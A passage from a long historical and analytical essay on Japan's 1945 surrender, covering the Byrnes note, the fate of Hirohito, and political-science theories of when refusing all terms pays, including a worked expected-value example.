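In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to bring about the surrender. Japan's leaders did not offer to surrender after Hiroshima, and their diplomacy still depended on Stalin. Once he attacked, they had no mediator left and faced the prospect of Soviet troops in Japan. If Hasegawa is right, Truman and Byrnes may have lengthened the war by leaving Stalin out of the Potsdam Declaration. Stimson's draft had a space for a Soviet signature, and three days after the declaration came out, Stalin offered to sign it, but Truman and Byrnes refused. If Stalin had signed, Togo would have known at once that the Soviets would not mediate.

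Sadao Asada gave the bombs more weight. He argued in a 1998 article that they struck Japan directly, while the fighting in Manchuria was far away, and that they helped the generals save face by blaming American science for the defeat. Frank adds that commanders in Manchuria badly underestimated the invasion, reporting three Soviet infantry divisions when there were fifteen, not counting the forces advancing from the west. General Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, reacted to the Soviet attack by drafting a plan to fight on, perhaps under military rule, and Anami approved of it.

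When the emperor explained his decision to surrender, he repeatedly cited the bombing, the situation at home, and his loss of faith in the plan to defeat an invasion. He mentioned the Soviet attack much less. But he was often speaking to generals he had to persuade, and he may not have told them all his reasons.

The two shocks came so close together that nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. The bombs threatened the army's plan, because a country with enough of them might not need to invade. The Soviet attack finished off Togo's plan. On 12 August Yonai called both "gifts from the gods", because they let the government stop the war without admitting its troubles at home. Several leaders, including Konoe and Kido, feared that hungry and exhausted Japanese would rise against the throne.

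Even after both blows, at least half the council held out for four conditions, so an assurance about the throne alone would have been very unlikely to persuade them before August.

### Would an earlier offer have worked?

In June it would almost certainly have failed. The Japanese leadership was formally committing itself to a final battle, and heavy American losses in the continuing fighting on Okinawa seemed to confirm that such a battle could succeed. Frank points out that none of the eight men claimed, even after the war, that any particular terms would have led Japan to surrender before Hiroshima. Grew's vague statement might have helped Kido argue for a direct approach to Washington, but Anami and the two chiefs of staff would probably have seen it as proof that American morale was cracking.

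Kenneth Pyle, a historian of Japan, thinks the demand for unconditional surrender began doing damage much earlier. He argues that it provoked "unconditional resistance" and that Roosevelt should never have adopted it. His argument is hard to test because it supposes a negotiated peace with a government that in 1943 still held most of its empire and showed no sign of giving it up.

Stimson's clause had a better chance in late July. Wiley's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* describes a leadership divided between men who would have sacrificed everything to fight on and men who wanted peace and were ready to concede a good deal. The Foreign Ministry preferred the narrow definition of the *kokutai*. The proposals Konoe was to take to Moscow allowed for democratic government and even, in the worst case, Hirohito's abdication. With a promise about the dynasty, Togo and Kido might have persuaded the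 emperor to intervene two weeks earlier than he did.

A promise to keep the throne probably would not have been enough to end the war sooner. The generals and Toyoda demanded three other conditions on 9 August, and the promise would have met none of them. The emperor would still have had to overrule the armed forces before Hiroshima, while he could hope for help from Stalin. Bix doubts that Hirohito wanted to, and blames the delay mainly on him and his advisers, who were protecting the throne's powers as well as its existence. Japan's offer of 10 August did reserve the emperor's "prerogatives" as sovereign, while Stimson's clause allowed only for a constitutional monarch.

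Zachary Shore, another reviewer in Stoler and colleagues' roundtable, answers that nobody in Washington could know this, and that the offer was worth making because so many lives depended on it. He has a good case. The first atomic bomb would not be ready until early August, so Truman could have included the clause on 26 July without delaying anything. Gallicchio objects that the Japanese would have taken it as weakness and held out for more, but the generals were already holding out for more. The serious drawbacks were political. Truman would have angered many Americans and given up some of his freedom to reform Japan, though not much, given how Stimson had hedged the clause.

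An assurance on 7 or 8 August would have had the best chance of the three. Togo was about to ask for one, and the emperor was close to giving up on the army's plan. Truman had told Stimson that he would take care of reassuring the Japanese, but he sent them no assurance after Hiroshima. If he had, the emperor might have stepped in a day or two sooner, which could have spared Nagasaki. The Japanese government would have had to move very fast, though, because the plane carrying the Nagasaki bomb took off several hours before the council met on 9 August. An earlier surrender might not have spared Manchuria, since Marshall expected the Soviets to march in whether or not Japan had surrendered. Frank estimates that more than 300,000 Japanese, most of them civilians, died in north-east Asia after the war ended.

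## How did Japan's emperor keep the throne?

In the early hours of 10 August 1945, Hirohito chose to surrender on a single condition. The Allies never promised that he would keep the throne, but he was still emperor when he died in January 1989. The two sides exchanged four short notes through Switzerland between 10 and 14 August, and historians still disagree about whether the surrender that followed was conditional.

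### Japan's offer and the meeting in Truman's office

Togo had proposed the narrow condition that Japan keep its imperial house. At the conference in the palace bomb shelter, Baron Hiranuma insisted on broader wording, and the emperor accepted it. In its offer, printed in ibiblio's *Surrender of Japan*, Japan accepted the Potsdam Declaration on the understanding that nothing in it would harm "the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". It also asked for "an explicit indication" that the Allies agreed.

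Under the constitution of 1889 the emperor's prerogatives included supreme command of the armed forces, so an emperor who kept them all could have overruled an occupying general. In the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, Richard Frank reports that State Department officials warned that he could block any reform. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, follows Hasegawa in tracing the phrase about prerogatives to Hiranuma's belief that the emperor ruled as a living god. Togo's own version would have been compatible with a constitutional monarchy, so the peace party sent Washington a larger demand than it needed.

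According to History News Network's *The Atomic Bomb, War Room Intrigue and Emperor Hirohito's Decision to Surrender*, Truman called in Byrnes, Stimson, Forrestal and Leahy and asked whether they could treat Japan's message, "with so large a 'but'", as unconditional surrender. Stimson, Forrestal and Leahy wanted to accept it. Stimson argued that the emperor could persuade Japanese troops to lay down their arms, and he wanted a quick reply so that the Americans could occupy Japan before the Soviets claimed a share. Byrnes thought that the Japanese had in effect refused the Allied terms. His aide Walter Brown noted that he also feared the reaction at home, where accepting would lead to the "crucifixion" of the president. Forrestal then suggested that a change of wording might make the offer acceptable. Truman liked the idea and asked Byrnes to draft a reply.

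The historian Richard Overy writes in *Struggling to End the War* (American Heritage, 2026) that the reply was ambiguous because Congress was pressing Truman and Byrnes to accept the Japanese request and stop the bloodshed. But Truman also faced pressure from the other side. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet that afternoon that 153 of 170 telegrams on the peace rumours favoured hard terms. Truman also told the cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing.

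### The Byrnes note

Byrnes did not give the Japanese the explicit answer they had asked for. In the Byrnes note of 11 August, he wrote that from the moment of surrender the authority of the emperor and his government "shall be subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied powers", which ruled out preserving the emperor's prerogatives. The emperor would have to authorize the signing of the surrender and order his forces everywhere to stop fighting. The "ultimate form of government" would depend on the freely expressed will of the Japanese people.

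The Potsdam Declaration had mentioned the people's will only in describing the peaceful and responsible government that Japan would need before the Allies left. Byrnes's note applied the phrase to the form of government, which included the monarchy. A hopeful Japanese reader could also infer from the emperor's role in issuing commands after the surrender that the Allies intended to leave him in place for the time being. But the note set no limit on what the Supreme Commander could do to him later.

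An earlier American draft, printed by the State Department, would have made the emperor sign the surrender terms himself. The British thought this unwise, and Byrnes changed the text so that the emperor only had to authorize others to sign. The Soviets agreed to the note after a long argument in Moscow with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, about whether they could also have a supreme commander in Japan.

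### The quarrel in Tokyo

The note reached Tokyo early on 12 August. Foreign Ministry officials translated "subject to" with a phrase meaning roughly "placed under the restrictions of", while the army's translators chose a word closer to "subordinate". Umezu and Toyoda sent the emperor a memorandum arguing that acceptance would desecrate his dignity and make Japan virtually a "slave nation". The emperor told them they were jumping to conclusions. Hiranuma objected to letting the people decide the form of government because he believed the emperor's authority came from the gods.

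Hirohito seems to have minded this less than Hiranuma did. Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the emperor was quick to give up his constitutional prerogatives to save the imperial house, and was willing to trust the Japanese people with its future.

At a cabinet meeting on 13 August, Anami argued that Japan still had some power to fight and that insisting on four conditions would not necessarily prolong the war. Suzuki favoured accepting the note because he saw in it a "dim hope in the dark" of preserving the emperor. He refused Anami's request to postpone the decision. He said that if they missed that day, the Soviets would take Hokkaido, Japan's northern main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. Japan, he argued, had to end the war while it could still deal with the United States.

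The Japanese public knew nothing of these negotiations. In a letter to Stimson on 11 August, reproduced in *America at war! (1941-1945)*, Byrnes wrote that it was "of the first importance" to tell them about the offer and the reply. On the morning of 14 August, American bombers dropped millions of leaflets describing both. Kido found one and warned the emperor that they might set off a rebellion. Hirohito summoned his ministers and military chiefs that morning, listened once more to Anami, Umezu and Toyoda, and told the government to accept the note. That night army officers tried and failed to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender announcement. Anami killed himself before the emperor's broadcast.

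Hasegawa thinks Japan might have surrendered on 11 or 12 August if Byrnes had explicitly allowed for a constitutional monarchy. That assurance would certainly have helped Suzuki, who could offer his colleagues only a faint hope. It may not have satisfied Anami, who still wanted his other three conditions.

### What each government told its public

In its note of 14 August, the Japanese government announced that the emperor had issued a rescript, or formal proclamation, accepting the Potsdam terms. The note neither repeated nor withdrew the government's reservation about his prerogatives. Truman told Americans that the reply contained "no qualification" and was a full acceptance of the Potsdam Declaration, "which specifies the unconditional surrender of Japan". This overstated the declaration, which had demanded unconditional surrender only from Japan's armed forces. Even in the document they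 signed on the battleship *Missouri* on 2 September, quoted by ibiblio, the Japanese proclaimed the unconditional surrender of the military headquarters and the armed forces, although the document also bound the emperor and government to carry out the declaration.

In his radio address on 15 August, Hirohito told his subjects that he had been able to "safeguard and maintain" the structure of the imperial state, and he did not use the word "surrender". Two days later, in a separate rescript to soldiers and sailors, he said he was making peace "in order to maintain our glorious *kokutai*". The Japanese thus heard that the one thing their leaders had held out for was safe, even though Americans heard that Japan had surrendered unconditionally.

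### Did the Allies grant a condition?

In *Conditional Surrender*, Shuster and Shimodaira (2020) argue that the Allies compromised by letting the emperor keep a role, and that this helped persuade Japan to surrender and later made the country more stable. The sequence fits their view, since the Japanese asked about the emperor, surrendered after getting a reply, and kept him. But the Allies could have let him stay for their own reasons, without having promised anything.

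Frank argues that the Allies refused the condition and never pledged to keep Hirohito. His best evidence comes from the first weeks of the occupation, when Japanese officials studied the Potsdam Declaration and argued that their surrender was a contract with conditions. The staff of General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander, told them it was not.

Truman had approved an instruction to MacArthur on the subject on 6 September. He told MacArthur that American relations with Japan "do not rest on a contractual basis" and that he should not take any questions from the Japanese about the scope of his authority (Truman Library, 1945). MacArthur was still to carry out the Potsdam Declaration in full, but only because it was American policy, "stated in good faith". Acheson (1945) reported in *Memorandum for the President* that MacArthur asked to publish the instruction because he expected it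 to have "a most beneficial and salutary effect". The White House released the instruction on 24 September.

Churchill had drawn this distinction for Germany, between what a winner announces and what it is obliged to do. The instruction shows that the American government did not consider itself bound. It is weaker evidence about the negotiations, because Truman approved it three weeks after the Japanese had accepted, too late for them to change their minds.

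A third view is that Byrnes deliberately left the point ambiguous. The National Security Archive's editor finds his wording vague enough for Japanese readers to believe they could settle the emperor's future themselves. Truman's diary entry for 10 August supports this view, saying that the Japanese wanted to keep the emperor and that "we'd tell 'em how to keep him, but we'd make the terms." Byrnes and Truman had already cut Stimson's clause promising a constitutional monarchy when they revised the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese had asked about the emperor directly, so Byrnes can hardly have left out an answer by accident.

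The Allies plainly refused the condition Japan had sent, about the emperor's prerogatives. They neither granted nor refused Togo's original condition, about the throne itself. Calling the surrender conditional is therefore misleading, because Hirohito had no promise to hold the Allies to. But Frank's account understates the encouragement in the Byrnes note, which Suzuki used to argue for acceptance.

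### Why the Americans kept Hirohito

Before Potsdam, the State Department had recommended that the emperor proclaim the surrender and order his forces to stop fighting. In a paper it later printed, the department also recommended keeping him in seclusion outside Tokyo, under protective custody. He stayed in his palace instead, and the Americans needed him immediately because Japan had more than three million servicemen overseas, many of them undefeated. American codebreakers intercepted messages on 12 and 13 August showing that some in the army would rather see the army destroyed than surrender.

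Hirohito sent members of his family abroad to tell the commanders in person to surrender. Japanese forces surrendered in separate ceremonies in Saigon, Singapore and Nanjing, though fighting with the Soviets continued in places into late August. MacArthur also needed Hirohito's government in Japan, because he had few administrators who spoke Japanese and his troops were going home quickly.

MacArthur could use the emperor without guaranteeing his future. Allied policy, according to a document held by the National Library of New Zealand, was "to use the existing form of government in Japan and not to support it". In a Gallup poll of Americans in June 1945, a third of respondents wanted to execute the emperor, and 37 percent wanted to try, imprison or exile him. Only 7 percent wanted to leave him alone or use him as a puppet. In September, a resolution introduced in the Senate called for his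 trial. Truman would have found it much harder to promise in July that Hirohito could keep the throne than to quietly let him keep it afterwards.

On 29 November 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered MacArthur to start secretly collecting evidence against the emperor. The order, transcribed by the blogger dancept1 (2021) in *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals*, describes Hirohito as "not immune from arrest, trial and punishment as a War Criminal". The chiefs expected the question of a trial to come up once the occupation could manage without him. They would have had no reason to send the order if they had thought the Byrnes note protected him.

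MacArthur had little interest in a trial. Newspapers reported on 20 December that he would not name Hirohito a war criminal or force him to abdicate unless evidence of guilt emerged or his superiors ordered it, according to Papers Past's *Hirohito's Position*. On 1 January 1946 the emperor issued a rescript denying that he was divine. MacArthur praised him the same day for taking "a leading part in the democratization of his people", in a statement published as U.S. Army Forces, Pacific's *Gen. MacArthur Sees Liberalism in Imperial Rescript* (1946).

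MacArthur cabled his reply to the Joint Chiefs on 25 January. The National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower* (2003) summarizes it. He reported that he had found no evidence of war crimes by the emperor, and warned that charging him would throw Japan into confusion and require a longer occupation with more soldiers and officials. He thought he might need a million troops. Frank calls the cable a whitewash based on an investigation that never took place. Since before the surrender, MacArthur had planned to tell the Japanese that the militarists had betrayed their emperor, so that Hirohito could lead them into peace and endorse the occupation's reforms.

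MacArthur's warning about disorder was better founded than his verdict on the evidence. Japan faced a famine in 1946 that could have killed millions, and Frank accepts that it was prudent to keep an emperor who could help calm the country. American food shipments prevented the famine.

The Allies never formally cleared Hirohito. According to Papers Past's *Hirohito Not to Be Prosecuted as a War Criminal*, the Joint Chiefs ordered MacArthur in January 1946 not to prosecute him. In April the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set occupation policy, ordered the arrest and trial of Japanese war criminals. Acheson (1946) explained in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain American Diplomatic and Consular Officers* that this order barred any action against the emperor without a special directive from the commission. The commission never issued one. Prosecutors indicted 28 Japanese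 leaders on 29 April, and in June the chief prosecutor, Joseph Keenan, announced that Hirohito would not be tried, although Australia had wanted to prosecute him.

Keenan then had to keep the emperor out of the evidence. On 31 December 1947 the wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo, testified that no Japanese subject would go against the emperor's will, which implied that Hirohito had approved the war. Keenan arranged through intermediaries for Tojo to correct this, and a week later Tojo testified that the emperor had agreed to war only reluctantly. Frank thinks the Americans should have made Hirohito abdicate and accept responsibility once the famine had passed. Japan had fought the war in his name, and his immunity distorted its politics and its relations with the countries it had invaded.

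### The constitution of 1947

In April 1946 the State, War and Navy departments agreed, in the State Department's *Treatment of the Institution of the Emperor of Japan* (1946), that they would favour a republic if the Japanese wanted one, but that the great majority evidently did not. MacArthur should therefore help the Japanese turn the throne into a constitutional monarchy. The departments wanted to change the constitution's articles on the emperor's sacred status and sovereign powers, and to stop schools teaching that he was divine. MacArthur was to order such reforms only if the Japanese government proved unwilling to make them.

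By then MacArthur had gone much further. In February he had rejected a cautious Japanese draft of a new constitution, and his staff had written another in about a week. When General Courtney Whitney delivered it to Japanese ministers on 13 February, he told them that MacArthur was under growing pressure to put the emperor on trial and that accepting the draft would make the emperor practically unassailable. The ministers accepted the draft's main principles.

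The old constitution had made the emperor sovereign and called him "sacred and inviolable". The new one vested sovereignty in the people and made him "the symbol of the State and of the unity of the People". He had no powers of government, and even his ceremonial acts needed the cabinet's approval. The lower house passed the new constitution by 421 votes to 8 in August 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947. Unlike the Italians, the Japanese never held a referendum on their monarchy, so their "freely expressed will" took the form mainly of a parliamentary vote on a text foreigners had drafted.

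### Did the surrender have to come first?

Defenders of the demand can argue that MacArthur could take away the emperor's powers only because Japan had surrendered without a promise to protect the throne. If the Allies had made one, Japanese officials might have invoked it against every reform. Even without such a promise, they asked the Americans on 17 August to limit the occupation to specified areas, and they later claimed that the surrender was a contract. Whitney's warning in February 1946 also worked only because the Allies could still put Hirohito on trial.

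But this is mainly a reason not to grant the prerogatives that Hiranuma wanted. Stimson's clause had offered only a constitutional monarchy, and Japan got almost exactly that in 1947. The clause did not cover Hirohito himself, so Whitney could still have raised the threat of a trial. Japan would also have had to accept the occupation and disarmament that the rest of the Potsdam Declaration demanded.

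Japanese ministers might have argued that a constitutional monarch should keep some formal powers, and Stimson's clause would have strengthened their case. MacArthur would then have had to overrule them. The Allies could have promised to keep the dynasty and still given him the power to do so by making the emperor's authority subject to the Supreme Commander, as the Byrnes note did.

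## When does it pay to refuse all terms?

Truman could have promised to keep Japan's dynasty without giving up much. A winner who lets a hostile government keep its army takes a far bigger risk, because that government may use it again. Political scientists have tried to work out when fighting on makes more sense than taking that risk, and most start from the puzzle of why states fight at all.

### Why a settlement should usually beat a war

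James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out the puzzle with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, the $50 they would win on average minus the $20 they pay. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

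The same reasoning works for states. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning it, and let a and b be each side's losses from fighting. State A can expect p − a from a war, and state B can expect 1 − p − b. Both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so larger losses from fighting should leave more settlements that both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

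Rational leaders can still fail to reach a bargain if they disagree about who is stronger. If both players are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them. They could tell each other how strong they are, but a weak government has reason to claim that it is strong. Fighting tends to settle this kind of disagreement. In 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over which of them would dominate Germany, and a single battle decided it. The war was over within two months (Weisiger 2013, *Logics of War*). In 1945 Japan's generals likewise hoped that one bloody battle on Kyushu would improve the American offer.

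Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it later. He and Weisiger both use the example of a state that is growing stronger while its rival declines. The rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength if the declining state leaves it alone for now. But the declining state would have to keep its side of the bargain first, by not attacking while it still could, and nothing would force the rising state to keep its promise once it was strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight at once, even though both states know the war will harm them.

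Fearon also considers disputes over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne. A quarrel over who should be king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War, and he remarks that doubtless nobody thought of having the candidates take turns. He doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, since states can usually add money or other concessions, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with building contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that these cases are really commitment problems. Two claimants could toss a coin for a throne, but each would have to trust the other to accept a loss. Hiranuma and Acheson both treated the Japanese throne as indivisible, but MacArthur's staff divided it by letting Hirohito keep the title without the powers.

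### Distrust and total victory

In *How Wars End*, Reiter explains that some states insist on total victory against appalling odds because a battle can show which side is stronger but can't make a treacherous government trustworthy. He told Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books, that a state which fears its enemy in the long term may ignore the costs of the war and its own doubts about winning. Complete victory lets it annex the enemy's land, occupy the country or replace its government, leaving the enemy unable to break a peace agreement.

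By Reiter's count, about a quarter of all wars between 1815 and 1992 ended this way. He includes every war in which the winner annexed the loser or imposed a new government on it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, who reviewed the book, thinks even this generous count leaves it unclear why most wars stop short of total victory, if only total victory reliably cures distrust. Reiter answers that a state may lose hope of winning, expect the fighting to become much more damaging, capture territory that makes a new attack harder, or find a third party to guarantee the peace. Slantchev finds these answers reasonable but incomplete, because states could in principle divide the territory or find a guarantor without fighting first.

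Weisiger uses a much stricter test. He counts only demands for unconditional surrender that he calls sincere, meaning that the side making the demand refused to negotiate even when its losses were heavy and victory was uncertain. This excludes Grant's demand at Fort Donelson, and local demands such as Britain's to the Argentine garrison in the Falklands in 1982. He finds only four qualifying wars between states since 1816: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the European and Pacific halves of the Second World War, and the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Relative to population, they were among the bloodiest of the period. Half of all wars last about four months or less, but the 10 percent that are both long and intense account for 86 percent of battle deaths over two centuries.

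Weisiger also points out that distrust alone shouldn't rule out a settlement. Even a thoroughly hostile government will usually keep the peace if breaking it would do it too much harm. Reiter agrees that other remedies often require less sacrifice than total victory, and gives the example of the Soviet Union, which the United States distrusted for decades but deterred from attacking. Refusing all terms makes sense only if the enemy seems indifferent to the harm it would suffer in a war, or if the balance of power is about to shift in its favor. Roosevelt evidently thought the Axis governments were indifferent to that harm. He predicted, in a passage Weisiger quotes, that unless the Allies disarmed them they would "again, and inevitably, embark upon an ambitious career of world conquest".

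Weisiger thinks such beliefs are often mistaken and arise in a similar way each time. One state attacks because it fears that its neighbor will threaten it later. The neighbor has no such plans, so it can't take the explanation seriously and concludes that the attacker simply loves war. His clearest case is Paraguay, whose ruler, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil and Argentina because he feared what they would do as Paraguay declined. The Brazilians had not tried to reassure him, apparently because they thought it was obvious they meant no harm. They decided he was a tyrant with unlimited ambitions and refused to negotiate, although he was willing to discuss peace through outside mediators. The war lasted six years, and Paraguay probably lost more than half its people.

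This account is less convincing as a criticism of Allied policy towards Hitler. Weisiger notes that historians have found no credible evidence for Roosevelt's belief that Hitler planned to invade the Americas through Brazil. But Hitler seized Prague within six months of signing the Munich agreement, and he attacked the Soviet Union less than two years after making a pact with Stalin. Whether he acted out of fear or ambition, the Allies had little reason to trust any agreement he signed.

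Deciding how far the distrust should extend is harder. If the problem is one leader, the winner may be able to negotiate with his successor, but if it is the army or the whole society, the winner cannot trust any successor. The Allies took the second view of Germany, so they would have refused terms to Beck as well as Hitler.

### Settling or fighting on: an example

Suppose a government is winning a war. It values total victory at 100, has a 0.9 chance of achieving it, and expects losses of 30 on the same scale from the remaining fighting. If the attempt fails, it gains nothing. The expected value of fighting on is then 0.9 × 100 − 30, or 60.

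The enemy now offers a settlement. The government values it at 80 if it holds and at −100 if the enemy later restarts the war. If q is the chance of renewed war, the settlement is worth 80(1 − q) − 100q, or 80 − 180q. When q is 0.05, the settlement is worth 71, which is better than fighting on. When q is 0.4, it is worth only 8, and the government should refuse. The two choices are equally good when 80 − 180q equals 60, the value of fighting on, so q is 1/9, or about 11 percent.

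That is a low threshold. A government with these values should reject a settlement that has an 85 percent chance of holding, even though it would save a good deal of fighting. It also has to estimate the enemy's future conduct quite precisely, since a risk of 5 percent and a risk of 15 percent call for opposite decisions. The threshold moves a long way if the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting on | Highest risk of renewed war worth accepting |
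|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 11% |
| A failed attempt is as bad as a renewed war (−100) | 50 | 17% |
| Total victory is worth only 80, because the occupation is expensive | 42 | 21% |
| The remaining fighting costs 50 | 40 | 22% |
| The chance of total victory is 0.6 | 30 | 28% |

In January 1943 the Allies had a long and destructive war ahead of them, so the lower rows describe their position better than the top one. But a settlement with Hitler would surely have carried more than a 28 percent risk of another war. If the risk was 50 percent, settling is worth −10, which is worse than even an uncertain fight.

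The calculation changes again as the war nears its end. If victory is 98 percent certain and would bring further losses of only 5, fighting on is worth 93. A settlement worth 80 would then be worse than continuing, even if the winner could be sure it would last. The loser would have to offer almost everything the winner could take by force.

The costs in this example are the winner's own future costs. Fighting on will not bring back the million men a government has already lost, though it may feel after such losses that it can't settle for less than total victory. Weisiger makes the same point about formal models of wars that states fight out of distrust. If fighting was the better choice at the start and a battle has changed nothing, it is still the better choice, so in the simplest models such wars end only when one side can no longer fight. In real wars, battles do change things. Weisiger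 finds that López became more willing to negotiate after repeated defeats showed him he would not get the large victory he had gone to war for.

### What a beaten enemy has to sell

The example assumes that losses in the remaining fighting are the same whatever the winner demands. Paul Kecskemeti thought this assumption was a mistake. He worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force, and in 1958 published a book on how France, Italy, Germany and Japan had surrendered in the Second World War. *Strategic Surrender*, a review by Amrine (1958) with the same title as the book, quotes Kecskemeti's view that surrender means "winner and loser agree to dispense with a last round of fighting". The loser gives up forces that could still do some damage, and the winner saves the lives and time it would have spent destroying them. A loser who can still resist therefore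 has something to offer, and a winner who refuses to give anything in return has to fight the last round. Strachan likewise writes that all wars end with negotiation, even those that end in unconditional surrender.

France still had a powerful fleet to bargain with in June 1940. According to Kecskemeti, surrendering on terms let the French keep part of their sovereignty and spared the Germans time-consuming final operations. He found that even Germany had some bargaining power left in May 1945, because Dönitz's slow surrender let 2.5 to 3 million German soldiers and civilians escape the Red Army.

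Kecskemeti also saw a practical danger in refusing to deal with an enemy government at all. If the winner waits for that government to collapse, there may be nobody left with the authority to order a surrender. The Americans avoided this in Japan by using the emperor's authority.

Amrine admired the book but thought some of Kecskemeti's claims went too far, including that it was "totally erroneous" to say there is no substitute for victory and that the atomic bombs had caused no significant change of attitude in Tokyo. The second claim is hard to reconcile with what the emperor said when he explained his decision to surrender.

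Ayres, another reviewer in 1958, raised the more basic difficulty that a loser can't judge what surrender will bring without knowing what the winner will do next. In June 1940 nobody in France had much idea how a totalitarian conqueror would treat a defeated country. Ayres thought the surrender amounted to total defeat, and that only the eventual Allied victory saved France from the consequences. This is the commitment problem from the loser's side. An army that has handed over its guns can't enforce the promises it received in return, as the Romanians found after 1944. Terms are therefore worth most to a loser when the winner has its own reasons to keep them.

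Kecskemeti and Reiter disagree less than they seem to, because they are largely talking about different things. Reiter's argument supports taking away the enemy's power to start another war, which may require disarmament, an occupation or a new government, but it doesn't support refusing every promise. Under Stimson's promise about the dynasty, Japan would still have been occupied and disarmed, and the dynasty could not have started a war without an army. Withholding the promise therefore did little to reduce the risk of another war.

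Stauffenberg's circle wanted Germany to keep its army and avoid occupation. No written guarantee could have made up for those concessions if the Allies were wrong about who would command the army in ten years.

A winner can also seek a settlement between total victory and trusting the enemy to keep the peace. After the First World War, France wanted to annex the Rhineland or make it independent, because any German attack would have to come through it and much of German industry was there. Its allies would agree only to keep German troops out of the region. Weisiger thinks Hitler would have found it significantly harder to threaten Europe if France had got its way. But the settlement would have been harsh for the people who lived there, and Germany would have had a strong motive to undo it.

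### The Senate and the study of surrender

Kecskemeti's book became notorious at a time when hardly anyone in Washington was discussing its argument. On 8 August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who wrote for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three research agencies working for the Defense Department were studying what would happen after an all-out nuclear attack, and that one of them was studying when it would be better to surrender than to continue a lost war. An editors' note above Amrine's review cites a correspondent who said that top Pentagon officials spent two hours doing nothing but searching for Phillips's sources. President Eisenhower was reportedly furious, and promised to stop any such project that was using government money.

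Many people assumed that the study was Kecskemeti's. According to Military Wiki, Senator Stuart Symington accused RAND of defeatism, and Congress banned spending tax money to study defeat or surrender of any kind. RAND replied that the book did not deal with a hypothetical American surrender, and that it discussed negotiation only in wars the United States would win.

The senators had the wrong book, but they were partly right. In a published letter, *More About Strategic Surrender*, General Phillips explained that he had meant a different agency, which he had not named. A Defense Department official had told senators that its study of all-out war included the conditions that might force either the Soviet Union or the United States to surrender. Phillips thought no honest study of an attack that might kill between 15 million and 90 million Americans could leave the question out. He quoted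 an Air Force general who had told him that as long as the United States could still resist, "we have something to bargain with". Kecskemeti had made the same point about beaten enemies.

It is hard to tell how much research the ban prevented. But in *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen*, a RAND paper on ending wars, Foster and Brewer (1976) complained that military analysts had concentrated on how wars start and how to fight them, and had largely ignored how to end them on acceptable terms.

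### Does total victory bring a longer peace?

The case for refusing terms depends on the claim that total victory removes distrust. If that is right, peace should last longer after total victory than after other endings, and historians and political scientists can check whether it does.

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, tested this on every period of peace after a cease-fire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. After allowing for other possible influences, such as shifts in the balance of power, the two countries' history of conflict, and outside intervention, they found that peace lasted significantly longer when the winner had imposed a new government on the loser. This benefit faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

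Lo and colleagues also found that the strength of the cease-fire agreement made almost no difference. In *Scraps of Paper* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna had found that stronger agreements lengthened peace, even after she allowed for how decisive the victory had been. She argued that former enemies can make peace last by changing each other's incentives, reducing uncertainty about intentions and managing accidents. The disagreement is surprising because Lo and colleagues built their data set by expanding hers. The cases they added may explain the difference, since a few large wars can change the result when there are so few to compare.

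If Fortna is right, the winner in the worked example can lower the risk of renewed war. If monitors and a demilitarized zone cut it from 40 percent to 10 percent, the settlement would be worth 62 instead of 8, slightly more than fighting on. If Lo and colleagues are right, the winner should not count on such measures and may have to change the enemy's government.

The finding about imposed governments could be biased in either direction. A winner can impose a government only on an enemy it has already crushed, and a crushed enemy is less likely to start another war whoever governs it. The winner often leaves troops behind as well. West Germany and Japan became democracies, but they also had American garrisons, growing economies and a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and it is difficult to separate these influences with so few cases. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because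 winners may replace a government only when they consider it especially dangerous, in which case peace would have been unusually short without the change.

A lasting peace between two states can also coexist with a great deal of violence inside one of them. Reiter wrote on the website E-International Relations in 2011 that Afghanistan and Iraq both had problems after the American invasions, but that neither was going to attack the United States. Denison (2020), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, defined success more broadly and described a growing consensus among scholars that operations to change foreign governments often fail and have harmful side effects. Both can be right, because the loser may never attack again while the winner spends years fighting insurgents or propping up the government it installed. In the worked example, a winner who expects this should value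 total victory at less than 100 and accept a riskier settlement instead.

The data are also a poor guide to whether a government should make the demand, because they classify wars by how they ended, not by what each side held out for. Iran insisted for years on the removal of Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi ruler who had invaded in 1980, but in 1988 it accepted a cease-fire that left him in power. A count of imposed governments includes that war among the ordinary settlements, even though Iran's refusal of terms had prolonged the fighting by years without achieving its aim.

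## Can the demand be morally justified?

A government that rejects a settlement and fights on chooses to have more people killed to gain what the settlement would not give it. Many of the dead will be conscripts and civilians who had no say in starting the war. Even if the choice succeeds, it may be wrong. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the case of Hiroshima, because defenders of the bombing usually argue that it saved lives, and how many it saved depends on what the Allies were demanding.

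### Anscombe's objection to an unlimited aim

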